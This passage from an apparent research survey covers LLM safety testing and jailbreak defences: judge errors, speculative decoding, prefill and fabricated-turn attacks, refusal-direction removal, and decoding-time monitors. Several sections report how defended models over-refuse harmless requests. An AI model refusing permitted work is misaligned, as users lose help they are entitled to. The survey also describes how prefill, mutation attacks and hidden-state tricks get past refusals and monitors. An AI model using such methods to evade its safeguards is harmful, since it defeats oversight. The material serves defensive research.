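A tester needs about 3,000 tries with no successful attack to show that the success rate per try is below 0.1%. A test of 300 such tries doesn't rule out a rate of 0.9%, at which a user who makes 100 tries would have a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

The limit also applies only to the kind of request and attack tested. If the tester drew 300 different requests at random and tried each once, the result limits the average rate of harmful answers across similar requests, but a few of those requests could still get harmful answers every time. If one request in 1,000 always gets a harmful answer, a random sample of 300 would miss all such requests with probability $0.999^{300}$, or 74%. Trying 60 requests five times each also produces 300 replies, but provides less information about how requests vary because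 it covers fewer of them.

Automated judges add their own errors. Testers can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so they usually have a language model identify the harmful ones. Xie and colleagues compared such judges with more than 7,000 human labels, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. A search for refusal phrases scored only 37%, GPT-4o scored 79%, and a small Mistral model trained on some of the human labels scored 81%. The trained judge's recurring mistakes included treating a harmless bulleted list as compliance and a disclaimer at the end of a harmful reply as a refusal. It also disagreed with people about replies that answered half of a request and declined the rest.

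The choice of judge can affect results more than the setting being tested. Chen and colleagues say their two judges, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, differ by around 10%. But for one 8-billion-parameter model without their training, they report 52.9% on StrongReject with DeepSeek and 32.3% with GPT-4o-mini, which also used a different judging prompt. A gap that large would hide most of the temperature effects described above.

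Judge errors distort the measured rate of harmful replies most when the true rate is low. Suppose 1% of replies are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of those and 2% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 replies, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 198. The measured rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true one, and more than two thirds of the flagged replies are safe.

Repeated tries make false alarms more likely. With the same judge, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have an 87% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 100 tries. Testers who report the best of many attempts therefore need people to check the apparent successes. A judge that misses harmful replies makes a model look safer than it is. If the judge catches only half of them, 300 tries without a flag show only that the true rate of harmful replies is below about 2%.

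### When a smaller model chooses some of the words

In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model, called the target, checks them all in one run. This is faster than running the target once per token. Google uses it in its AI search summaries, and common serving programs such as vLLM support it. Users generally can't tell whether it is on. Small models often refuse less reliably than large ones, so refusals could weaken if the target doesn't check the guesses strictly.

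In the exact version, the check works as follows. Let $q(x)$ be the target's probability for a token and $d(x)$ the draft model's.

1. The draft model proposes a token $x$.
2. The software accepts it with probability $\min(1, q(x)/d(x))$.
3. If the software rejects the token, it discards the later guesses and draws a replacement, giving each token a weight of $q - d$, or zero where that is negative.

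Suppose that in speculative decoding the target model would refuse with probability 0.99 and comply with probability 0.01, while a poorly trained draft model would refuse with probability 0.60 and comply with probability 0.40. The software accepts every refusal the draft model proposes, which contributes 0.60 to the final probability of refusal. It accepts only 2.5% (0.01/0.40) of proposals to comply, which gives a 0.01 probability of compliance. In the remaining 0.39 of cases it draws a replacement, which is always a refusal because only refusing has a positive weight. The final probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the same as the target's, so the draft model affects only the speed.

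Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested whether this holds in real software. The study compared replies with and without speculative decoding, using three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models in vLLM. At a temperature of zero, the exact rule keeps a guess only if it matches the target model's top choice. About 9% of replies still differed in the main experiment, which Kadadekar attributes to arithmetic rounding. Only 10 of 2,859 pairs of replies differed enough to change the safety score, and refusal rates on the main set of harmful requests stayed the same.

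The strongest test used a draft model that Kadadekar had trained to prefer harmful replies. On its own, it refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the normal draft model. The unchanged target model produced exactly the same text with either draft model in all 4,006 comparisons. The mathematics implies this result, but the test also shows that no shortcut or bug in the software let the harmful guesses through.

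Kadadekar's study could reliably detect only changes of at least about 7 to 8 percentage points for each pair of models, or about 4 when it pooled results. A run with a 70-billion-parameter target had no matching run without speculative decoding. The study also tested only a temperature of zero. The exact rule should preserve the target's probabilities at any temperature, but above zero a harmful draft model would have many more chances to expose a software bug.

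Lossy speculative decoding is faster because it accepts some guesses that the exact rule would reject. One version adds a constant to the acceptance probability:

$$\min\left(1, \frac{q(x)}{d(x)} + \epsilon\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the software in the earlier example accepts a proposal to comply 12.5% of the time instead of 2.5%. The overall chance of complying rises from 1% to 5%, while the share of all proposals it accepts rises only from 61% to 65%. Over ten tries, the chance of at least one harmful opening rises from 9.6% to 40%. A small gain in speed can therefore come with a large loss of safety when the target model's refusals depend on overruling the draft model.

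Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, measured this effect for six lossy methods. They paired small Qwen and Llama draft models with 8-billion-parameter targets and scored how much of the target's advantage over the draft model each method kept, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). On coding and mathematics, the methods averaged 0.91 with Qwen and 0.87 with Llama. On disguised harmful requests and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model has been asked to process, they averaged only 0.74 with Qwen and 0.72 with Llama.

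The loss of resistance is substantial when converted back into attack success rates. On its own, the Qwen target model gave harmful answers to 10.5% of the disguised requests, and the average lossy method raised this to about 26%. For Llama, the rate rose from 8.5% to about 34%. These averages cover settings from cautious to aggressive, and the methods differed widely. MARS kept nearly all of Qwen's resistance to disguised requests but made generation only 1.13 times as fast on them. SpecCascade made generation 1.6 times as fast and kept 0.57 of that resistance.

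Some of the loss may be noise, since exact speculative decoding should score 1 on every test but scored between 0.91 and 1.02 on the attacks. The average losses on the attacks are larger than this variation, but the smaller differences between individual methods may also be noise.

Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding here too, so temperature doesn't explain why they found harm and Kadadekar didn't. Kadadekar tested one looser rule, typical acceptance, and found no detectable change in safety, but at a temperature of zero that rule becomes almost as strict as the exact one. The six lossy methods still accept some tokens that aren't the target's top choice. MARS, for example, accepts the target's second choice if its logit is close enough to that of the first.

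Why does safety suffer more than coding or mathematics? Zhang and colleagues proved that the change in a model's average score on a test, where scores run from 0 to 1, is at most

$$\sum_t \mathrm{TV}_t \times I_t$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}_t$ is the total variation distance at position $t$, the amount of probability the lossy rule moves between tokens. $I_t$ is the most that the choice of token at that position can change the expected score. In the example above, the lossy rule moves 0.04 of the probability from refusing to complying. If the opening fully decides whether the answer is harmful, $I_1$ is 1 and the average safety score falls by up to 0.04.

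The measurements showed that lossy rules shifted the most probability at the start of a reply. On the attacks, early tokens also had the most influence on the score. In coding and mathematics, the influence was spread more evenly because a mistake at any step can spoil the answer.

SecureSD, a repair based on this finding, uses the exact rule for the first few tokens and the lossy rule after that. Using the exact rule for one token raised Qwen's score on disguised requests by 0.27, and using it for eight raised the score by 0.29. Llama's score rose by 0.04 with one token and by 0.32 with four. With four tokens, generation was almost as fast as before, and coding and mathematics scores barely changed. Qwen's gain was similar at every temperature tested from 0 to 1.

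The number of strict tokens has to suit the model, and an operator who tested only Qwen would have chosen too few for Llama. The repair also helped less against prompt injection, where eight strict tokens gained 0.22 for Qwen and 0.14 for Llama. If an attack let the reply open safely and turned it towards harm later, the harmful part would still be generated under the looser rule. An operator can avoid this by using exact speculative decoding throughout, which may be only slightly slower. On coding and mathematics tasks, which are closer to ordinary use than attacks are, the exact method made the Qwen target about 1.73 times as fast, compared with an average of 1.79 times for the lossy methods.

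## Can training make refusals hold when a user writes the start of the reply?

Ordinary safety training rarely includes replies that have already started to go wrong. The main remedy is to add training examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. On some models, this has cut the success rate of prefill attacks from above 50% to below 5%. However, the gains vary widely between models, and some models trained this way also refuse many harmless requests.

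### Training on replies that start badly

Qi and colleagues, who named the problem of shallow alignment, also tested this repair in 2024. Each of their "safety recovery examples" combines a harmful instruction $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$:

1. Draw a length $k$. Half the time it is zero, and otherwise it is any whole number from 1 to 100 with equal probability.
2. Show the model the instruction and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer.
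3. Train the model to continue with the refusal from that point.

When $k$ is zero, the example is an ordinary refusal, so the model keeps practising those too. At larger values, the harmful answer breaks off abruptly and an apology follows. The training objective is:

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha) \, \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

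Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a text, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the examples. The first term falls as the refusal becomes more likely after a harmful opening. The second term uses harmless instructions $x'$ and the original model's answers $y'$ to limit changes in how the model handles ordinary requests. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2, so the harmless examples carried four times as much weight as the harmful ones. They used only 256 harmful triplets. They started from the finished Llama-2 chat model because Meta had not published its full alignment process.

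The objective makes the harmful continuation less likely only indirectly, by making a refusal more likely, since the probabilities at each position add up to one. A 3% chance of turning back at each token would stop most long answers, because only $0.97^{100}$, or 4.8%, of harmful replies would run for another 100 tokens. If the chance were 0.1%, about 90% would. Even at 3%, the model would write about 32 more harmful tokens on average before it turned back, so a model that rarely completes a harmful answer can still write part of one.

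Recovery training greatly reduced the success of prefill attacks on Llama-2:

| Harmful tokens supplied | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also helped against attacks in which the user doesn't write any of the reply. The success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string to the request fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one test set and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. For an attack that tries many sampling settings, it fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on one test set and from 84.3% to 1.0% on another. This supports the view that these attacks partly exploit the same weakness as prefill. The model's answers to everyday instructions got only slightly worse. A judge preferred them to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

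### The cost in harmless requests

Everyday instructions rarely sound dangerous, so they are a weak test of over-refusal. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) compared recovery training with their own method by giving each model 50 harmless requests from XSTest, a collection of questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process. They also ran six attacks that change only the user's text. Each cell below gives the share of harmless requests answered, followed by the average attack success rate.

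| Model | Original | Recovery training | Fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72% / 14.2% | 30% / 2.2% | 46% / 1.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 98% / 10.9% | 26% / 2.2% | 92% / 0.5% |
| Gemma2-2B | 98% / 40.9% | 40% / 2.6% | 88% / 1.1% |
| Gemma2-9B | 100% / 47.5% | 100% / 39.6% | 76% / 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% / 28.5% | 98% / 9.0% | 96% / 1.1% |

On the first three models, recovery training made successful attacks rare, but the models then refused most of the harmless requests. On Gemma2-9B it barely changed either rate. Qwen2.5-14B did well on both, although the optimised-string attack still succeeded 43% of the time. Each request counts for two percentage points, so small differences mean little. Llama3-8B's drop from 98% to 26% is far too large to be noise. The recovery-trained models still answered about 96% to 97% of everyday instructions, which explains why the earlier test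 showed so little damage.

The choice of harmless training examples probably matters a lot. Coalson and Hong included 200 other XSTest requests in their method's training data, while the recovery recipe's harmless examples are all everyday instructions, so the comparison favours their method. A developer could add harmless but alarming-sounding requests to recovery training, which might avoid some of the over-refusal.

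### Giving the model several ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong build redundancy into refusal, so that a model still refuses when one mechanism fails. Engineers call a system fail-closed if it denies access when a part breaks, like a lock that stays shut in a power cut. Refusal in current models often fails open. Researchers can find a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activations that promotes refusal, and removing one such direction from Llama3-8B raised its rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 92%.

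Their training repeats three steps for ten rounds:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove this direction and all those from earlier rounds while the model processes harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse those requests anyway, while keeping its predictions on harmless requests close to the original model's.

The removal is a projection. If $a$ is an activation and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, the model continues with

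$$a' = a - QQ^{\top}a$$

For example, removing the single direction $(1, 0)$ turns an activation of $(3, 2)$ into $(0, 2)$. The model can no longer use the first component to refuse, so it has to learn to refuse using what remains. This worked on Llama3-8B, where removing all ten directions after training raised harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. When training removed only the newest direction in each round, removing all ten afterwards raised harmful answers to 97%.

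Coalson and Hong then supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of a reply that agreed to the request. Across the five models, fail-closed training cut the average attack success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. After training, the rate stayed at or below 5.5% for both Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B, but between 83.5% and 87.5% for Llama3-8B. Without Llama3-8B, the average would be about 6%.

Llama3-8B also had the study's best result on text-only attacks, at 0.5%. Strong resistance to adversarial requests is therefore weak evidence of resistance to prefill. The trained model still mostly refused when the researchers removed refusal directions recomputed after training, with harmful answers at 0% or 17% depending on the method used to find the directions. If prefill worked mainly by suppressing a refusal direction, this model should have resisted it.

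Kwon's experiments suggest why it didn't. In the small models tested, no single direction, layer or attention head controlled refusal. *J-Anchor* (2026) found that the internal refusal signal fades by the end of a prefill to the level seen with a harmless request, while a signal of harm remains detectable. Backup directions may not help if the supplied text weakens all of them together. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need training that includes prefilled replies.

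### Pushing the effects of safety training further

Another approach is to strengthen the changes that safety training has already made. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* compares a chat model with its base model to find "base-favoured" tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. Most are punctuation, formatting and common words. The researchers treat these tokens as a sign of unfinished training, though by definition training has already made them less likely.

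They first tested the idea during decoding. At each step, they lowered the logits of base-favoured tokens in proportion to the gap between the two models. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success of a four-token prefill from 47.5% to 0.2%. But it requires running the base model alongside the chat model, so they trained a new model to imitate a "teacher" with these logits:

$$u_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\,u_{\text{chat}} - 0.2\,u_{\text{base}}$$

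The teacher exaggerates the differences between the chat model and the base model. A token that scores 3 in the chat model and 1 in the base model gets 3.4 from the teacher, while a token that scores 1 in the chat model and 3 in the base model gets 0.6. A second term in the training loss penalises the squared logits of the 100 tokens in harmful text that the base model most favours relative to the chat model. This is a crude way to make those tokens unlikely, because it pushes logits towards zero, which lowers positive logits but raises negative ones.

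The trained models resisted longer prefills much better, though again unevenly:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

On Llama-2-7B, recovery training reached 0.8%, so the more complicated method had almost no advantage there. On Qwen-3-8B, when replies began with a harmful opening, the training also raised the number that were safe and explicitly reasoned about safety from 9 to 196 out of 384. Scores on general tests such as MMLU hardly changed, but those tests measure knowledge and reasoning, not over-refusal.

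The researchers also tried to repair models that had lost some of their safety during further training on ordinary instructions. Prefill attacks succeeded 44.5% of the time against the repaired models, compared with 69.3% to 73.4% against models trained with three methods designed to preserve safety. The rate before any of this training was 47.4%, so the repair did little more than restore the original level of protection. The repaired models failed on at most 1% of plain harmful requests, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the remaining weakness to prefill attacks.

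### How long a harmful opening can training withstand?

Qi and colleagues trained on up to 100 supplied tokens but tested only up to 40, so their results don't show whether refusals hold beyond the lengths in the training data. Coalson and Hong tested up to 25 tokens. A user with prefill access can choose to write a longer harmful passage, which gives the model more text to continue from.

*ShallowDefend* directly measures this decay, though for a different kind of training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train its model, which assesses and decides before it replies, on conversations whose nature they knew in advance. In the simpler version, the model earns a reward when it both labels the final request correctly and writes a reply. This version raised the average share of safe replies to multi-turn attacks from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3-8B.

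To measure depth, the researchers fixed the decision as a refusal for each of 104 requests, then supplied the first $k$ tokens of a real harmful reply and let the model continue. In models that had only the instructions to assess and decide, a few tokens removed most of the protection. In the trained Llama model, protection was still high after a short passage and declined gradually as the passage grew. In the trained Qwen3 model, it declined faster, until training made little difference.

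This may be because reinforcement learning, unlike recovery training, gives the model little practice at stopping a harmful reply once it has begun. *ShallowDefend* explicitly excludes attackers who write the start of the reply from its threat model, and covers only users who can write nothing but their own messages. That is reasonable for an ordinary chat app, but the paper's main safety figures don't apply to an API that accepts prefill.

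This defence also made the models refuse more harmless requests. With the simpler reward, refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% on Qwen3. On XSB, another set of harmless requests, refusals rose from 30.0% to 54.4% on Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% on Qwen3. On Qwen3, a version that used a separate model to score replies refused fewer of these requests but was also less safe.

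### Examples in the prompt instead of new training

Instead of retraining the model, which costs more, developers can place a few example conversations before the user's request. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on nine open-weight models in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, supplying the first six tokens of each reply.

Putting examples of plain refusals in the prompt often failed. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate for Vicuna-7B was 93.7% with these examples and 92.5% without any. Examples that began agreeably and then turned to a refusal worked much better, reducing the rate to 15.2%. For Falcon-11B, the rate fell from 94.2% to 0.2%. Recovery training teaches the same switch from agreeing to refusing, so the result suggests that many models can already make it if the prompt shows them how.

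However, the effect was unreliable. Mistral-7B's attack success rate fell only from 95.4% to 84.8%, or to 63.1% with more varied examples. On the broader SORRY-Bench requests, Vicuna-7B's rate barely changed, going from 68.2% to 68.7%. Xue and colleagues note that the defence often depends on how closely the examples resemble the request. It also weakened when the attacker combined prefill with a manipulative message, which raised Vicuna-7B's rate on a third test set from 10% to between 72% and 78%. Most models also refused many harmless requests, and larger models did no better on this. Using more examples lowered the attack success rate but didn't fix these problems. Eight examples were a reasonable compromise between protection and prompt length.

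### Attackers who adapt to the training

A model can learn to resist particular openings without learning to resist prefill in general, so *INSEP* (2026) uses separate openings for training and testing. At every training step, each harmful request gets a new opening, drawn at random from a pool of 86 that vary in tone and layout. Testing with separate openings is a stronger test than reusing the training pool, but a real attacker can also search for openings that work against the finished model.

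For three of their six text-only attacks, Coalson and Hong reran the attack's search on every defended model, so the attack could adapt to the new training. But their prefill test used fixed openings. The low rates for Gemma and Qwen therefore show resistance only to those openings, and a determined user might find more effective ones.

Trying several openings also raises the chance of success, just as repeating a request does. Qi and colleagues measured a 4.5% success rate for 40-token openings against the trained model. At that rate, at least one of 20 openings would succeed 60% of the time if each attempt were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because some requests fail with most openings.

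This gap can be large when an attacker keeps changing the user's text. Coalson and Hong tested an attack that makes random changes to a request until one version works. The recovery-trained Llama2-7B had an average attack success rate of 2.2% in their main tests, but this attack succeeded on 40.7% of requests within 1,200 tries and 58.0% within 7,200. Against the model with fail-closed training, the attack succeeded on 14.0% of requests within 7,200 tries, compared with 98.0% for the original model. Both kinds of training made the attack harder, and the success rates had almost stopped rising by 7,200 tries, so some requests seem to be well protected. But neither came close to guaranteeing that the model would refuse every request.

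The choice of measure can hide failures too. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses 23 openings for each harmful request and measures how much compliance prefill adds:

$$\text{PAR} = P(\text{comply} \mid \text{request, prefill}) - P(\text{comply} \mid \text{request})$$

Subtracting a model's compliance rate on plain requests from its rate on prefilled ones isolates the effect of the prefill. A model that complies with 5% of plain requests and 25% of prefilled ones scores 20 percentage points. But a model that complies with everything scores zero, the same as one that refuses everything, so testers also need to report the two rates separately.

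### Training against fabricated turns

Training faces a different problem when the user fabricates a turn by writing a whole earlier reply but not the start of the new one. The model can still open with a refusal, but the conversation may now appear to show that it has already helped with something harmful, which may make it more likely to comply again.

In February 2026, Anthropic measured the "full-turn prefill susceptibility" of Claude Opus 4.6. A language model acting as an auditor put harmful turns into the conversation in Claude's voice, and another model graded Claude's behaviour afterwards. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 slightly less vulnerable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not score partial-turn prefill, which the public API for Opus 4.6 does not accept.

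Anthropic's score is an average over about 2,400 investigations on several hundred topics, not an attack success rate. As with the company's other graded scores, a low average could include a few severe failures. The two models also differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which part of their training produced the improvement.

A model that resists partial prefill may still fail on fabricated turns, or the reverse. Recovery training teaches a model to abandon a reply midway, whereas a fabricated turn requires it to refuse at the start of a reply even though it appears to have complied earlier. A developer could train for this on conversations that contain harmful replies and end in a refusal, applying the training loss only to the refusal so that the model doesn't learn to imitate the harmful replies. The training data would also need conversations in which the model answers a harmless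 request after a harmful reply. Otherwise it might learn to refuse everything after one bad reply, including a user's request to correct it.

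## What can safety checks inside the decoding loop add?

Training has to prepare a model for every harmful opening in advance. But the operator also runs the software that picks each token. Like a user's settings, this software can shift scores, insert text or stop a reply, and researchers have used each of these controls as a defence. These defences run while the model is writing, so they can also catch harm that wasn't visible in the request.

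### Shifting the first few tokens

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It runs two versions of a model side by side: the ordinary chat model and an "expert", which is the same model after extra training on refusals. For each of the first few tokens, the software does the following:

1. It gets both models' probabilities for the next token.
2. It takes the most likely tokens from each model and lengthens the two lists until they share a set number of tokens. Only the shared tokens remain as candidates.
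3. It gives each candidate $x$ a new score, where $p$ is the chat model's probability, $p'$ is the expert's and $\alpha$ sets the strength:

$$s(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\bigl(p'(x) - p(x)\bigr)$$

4. It divides the scores by their sum and draws a token.

After that, the chat model continues alone with ordinary decoding. At $\alpha = 0$ the scores are the chat model's own, and at $\alpha = 1$ they are the expert's. Higher values exaggerate the difference between the two. Suppose the lists share two tokens, "answer" and "decline", and $\alpha$ is 1.5:

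| Token | Chat model | Expert | New score | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.08 |
| decline | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Choosing between these two tokens, the chat model alone would have declined a third of the time. The two models should mostly agree on a harmless request, so the scores should barely change. But if the extra training has made the expert refuse too much, the formula amplifies that tendency too.

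The method relies on shallow alignment, so changing two or three tokens can be enough, and the expert model adds little to the running time. But the method does not prevent a reply from turning harmful later. It may not help much against prefill either, since the expert model was trained only on ordinary refusals.

Adjusting token probabilities at every step would cover the whole reply, but it can ruin the text. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *CARE* with contrastive decoding, which subtracts a deliberately unsafe model's logits from the ordinary model's. On Qwen2.5-7B, raising the strength from 0 to 1 cut harmful replies from 12.3% to 6.6%, but the quality score of replies that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

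### Rolling back after a problem

CARE therefore leaves the text alone until a check fails. In the main experiments it worked like this:

1. The software holds back the latest 40 tokens, so the user sees the reply with a short delay.
2. Every 20 tokens, a guard model, which is a separate safety classifier, reads the request and the reply so far.
3. If the guard model flags the text, the software deletes the held-back tokens and returns the model to its earlier state.
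4. It generates 40 replacement tokens by a safer method and checks again, up to five times.

Hu and colleagues compared several ways of writing the replacement. Quality here is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the reply to one from GPT-4o, and waiting is the average number of tokens a user waits for.

| Method | Harmful replies | Quality | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
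| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.6% | about 0 | not given |
| Roll back, then draw again as before | 10.1% | 58.3 | 66 |
| Roll back, then contrastive decoding | 4.6% | 49.6 | 58 |
| Roll back, then self-criticism | 4.5% | 56.0 | 57 |

Sampling again without changing anything else helped little, presumably because the same model tends to produce similar text from the same starting point. In the self-criticism version, the software asks the model to criticise what it has just written, beginning with a set apology, and adds the criticism to the reply. The apology is effectively a prefill written by the operator rather than the user. Without the request for criticism, the apology cut harmful replies to 6.1%.

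Of the 57 tokens of waiting, 40 come from the initial delay. The other 17 come from rollbacks, which works out to a little over four for every ten replies on a test set of mostly risky questions. Holding back more text worked better than retrying more often, because a larger buffer lets the software return to a point before the reply went wrong. Extra retries stopped helping once the rate of harmful replies had fallen to around 4.5%, while a larger buffer brought it down to about 1%, with roughly 120 tokens of waiting.

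These results come from tests of one 7-billion-parameter model on one set of questions, without prefill attacks. Hu and colleagues didn't report how often the guard model flagged harmless replies, although the quality scores would partly reflect those errors.

### Monitoring hidden states

A guard model that rereads the reply every 20 tokens uses a lot of compute. A monitor can use less by reading the hidden states of the model being guarded, since that model has already processed the text. Hidden states are the internal activations that each layer computes for each token.

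Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, first recorded hidden states for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions, which gave them a harmless region and a harmful region in each of eight layers. During a reply, the monitor computes

$$r_t = d_{\text{harmless}}(h_t) - d_{\text{harmful}}(h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$ and each $d$ is its distance from the centre of a region, adjusted for how spread out that region is. A state at a distance of 9 from the harmless centre and 4 from the harmful one scores 5. The monitor averages the scores over the last eight tokens and the eight layers, then smooths the result. If it stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and the model itself judges the text so far. A verdict of "unsafe" ends the reply. A verdict of "safe" resets the score, and generation continues.

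Liu and colleagues tested 12 text-only attacks on four open-weight models. The average attack success rate fell from 52% to 2% on Llama-2-7B, from 57% to 4% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 75% to 10% on Mistral-7B and from 75% to 5% on Vicuna-7B. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the reply the maximum harm score of 5, so some partly harmful replies may have counted as safe. Attacks that hide the request in a cipher were harder to stop, and their average success rate fell only from 29% to 14%.

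The second step, consulting the judge, keeps false alarms down. Vicuna on its own refused 37% of the harmless XSTest requests, and TrajGuard added 1.5 percentage points. When the monitor could end replies without consulting the judge, false alarms rose by 18.4 points. A hidden state near the harmful region is therefore weak evidence of harm by itself, perhaps because a question about preventing a crime resembles one about committing it.

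TrajGuard added 5.2 milliseconds per token, compared with 38.5 for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier. It usually stopped a harmful reply after 18 to 33 tokens, though for one attack it took 86 tokens on average. The user sees those tokens unless the operator also holds text back, as in CARE.

In *SingProbe Technical Report*, Ant Group's Sing Team (2026) went further in reducing the overhead of such monitoring. SingProbe is a small trained network that reads hidden states from three layers and scores every token as the model writes it. The team built it into vLLM and SGLang, another common serving program, and released versions for 29 open-weight models. It increased the time between tokens by less than 0.5% with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests.

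SingProbe's accuracy was similar to that of much larger separate classifiers. Across eight sets of finished replies, the version for Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash averaged 0.873 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unsafe replies caught with the share of flags that are correct. The best separate classifier averaged 0.860. On five sets of ordinary questions, such as mathematics and programming, SingProbe wrongly flagged about one reply in 10,000, but this is weak evidence about false alarms in medicine or computer security. When the model wrote its own replies to three sets of risky requests, F1 averaged only 0.645. Few of those replies were unsafe, which lowers F1 even when a detector makes few mistakes. The reference labels were also majority votes of other detectors.

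SingProbe can also give some warning before harmful text appears. The Sing Team took 500 replies that were still safe, recorded SingProbe's score at the last token and generated eight continuations of each. About 2% of continuations became unsafe in the group with the lowest scores, compared with 43% in the group with the highest. Software could use these scores to drop risky drafts early. In a test on 16 difficult starting points, where about 76% of continuations were unsafe, discarding the half of the drafts with the highest scores reduced that to 53%. Discarding 90% reduced it to 22%, but this requires generating ten drafts for each one kept.

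The TrajGuard and SingProbe experiments did not include a user who supplies the start of the reply. Liu and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows the monitor and can inspect the model might find text that keeps the hidden states away from the harmful region.

### Filtering each token by its expected safety

The methods so far stop or rewrite a reply after its score has crossed a threshold. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, apply the threshold to each candidate token before it joins the reply. Let $V(x)$ be the probability that the finished reply will be safe if the next token is $x$ and the model then continues normally. The filter removes every token whose value is below a threshold $c$ and rescales the rest:

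$$\pi_c(x) = \frac{\pi(x)\,\mathbf{1}[V(x) \ge c]}{\sum_y \pi(y)\,\mathbf{1}[V(y) \ge c]}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's own probability, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose "apple", "pear" and "quince" have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and values of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90. With $c = 0.5$, the filter removes "pear", and the probabilities of "apple" and "quince" rise to 0.88 and 0.12. Constrained decoding applies the same kind of filter but uses a grammar instead of the safety estimate.

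If $V$ were known exactly, the filter could never make replies less safe on average, and it would rarely disturb a safe reply. Among replies that end safely, the average of the ratio $(1-V)/V$ stays the same from one token to the next. If 90% of the replies to a prompt are safe, the ratio starts at 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. With $c = 0.3$, the filter acts only when the ratio exceeds 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Because the ratio is never negative and its average stays at 0.11, it can exceed 2.33 in at most 0.11/2.33, or about 4.8%, of safe replies, and the filter would alter no more than that share.

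In practice, a small network has to estimate $V$ from hidden states, so these proofs no longer apply. Einbinder and colleagues recover one guarantee by testing the estimator on replies already known to be safe. They record the lowest estimate in each reply, then choose the highest threshold that keeps the share of replies falling below it within a set limit. With 999 safe replies and a limit of 5%, at most 49 may fall below the threshold. A new safe reply then has at most a 5% chance of being altered, provided it comes from the same source as the test replies.

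This guarantee holds for any estimator, even a useless one, because it limits only unnecessary changes to safe replies, not how many harmful replies get through. With a poor estimator, the operator has to set the threshold so low that the filter does little.

In tests on three sets of prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless replies from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%. But the settings allowed it to alter up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe replies respectively. An alteration can be a single redrawn token, which affects the user much less than a refusal, and the filtered replies stayed closer to the originals than those from three rival methods. However, the safety gains may be overstated, because the same Llama model labelled the estimator's training data and graded the results. The model's labels matched human labels for 91.4% of a sample of 280.

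### What a certificate covers

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) sets a limit on risk. Its decoder checks one claim at a time, usually a sentence or a line. If a guard model rates the text as too risky, the decoder returns to the end of the previous claim and samples again. If it gets stuck, it adds noise to the model's stored internal state to produce different text.

To certify the whole system, the operator runs it on $N$ sample prompts and records the average risk $\hat{R}$. The risk of a reply is one minus the probability that the guard model gives to "safe". With confidence $1-\delta$, the true average risk is then at most the largest $r$ for which

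$$\hat{R}\,\ln\frac{\hat{R}}{r} + (1-\hat{R})\,\ln\frac{1-\hat{R}}{1-r} \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

Kang and colleagues calculate a second limit from the binomial distribution and use whichever is lower. If the guard model finds no risk in 300 replies, the limit at 95% confidence is about 1%, the same as under the $3/n$ rule for 300 clean tries. If the average risk is 2% over 1,000 replies, the limit is about 3%.

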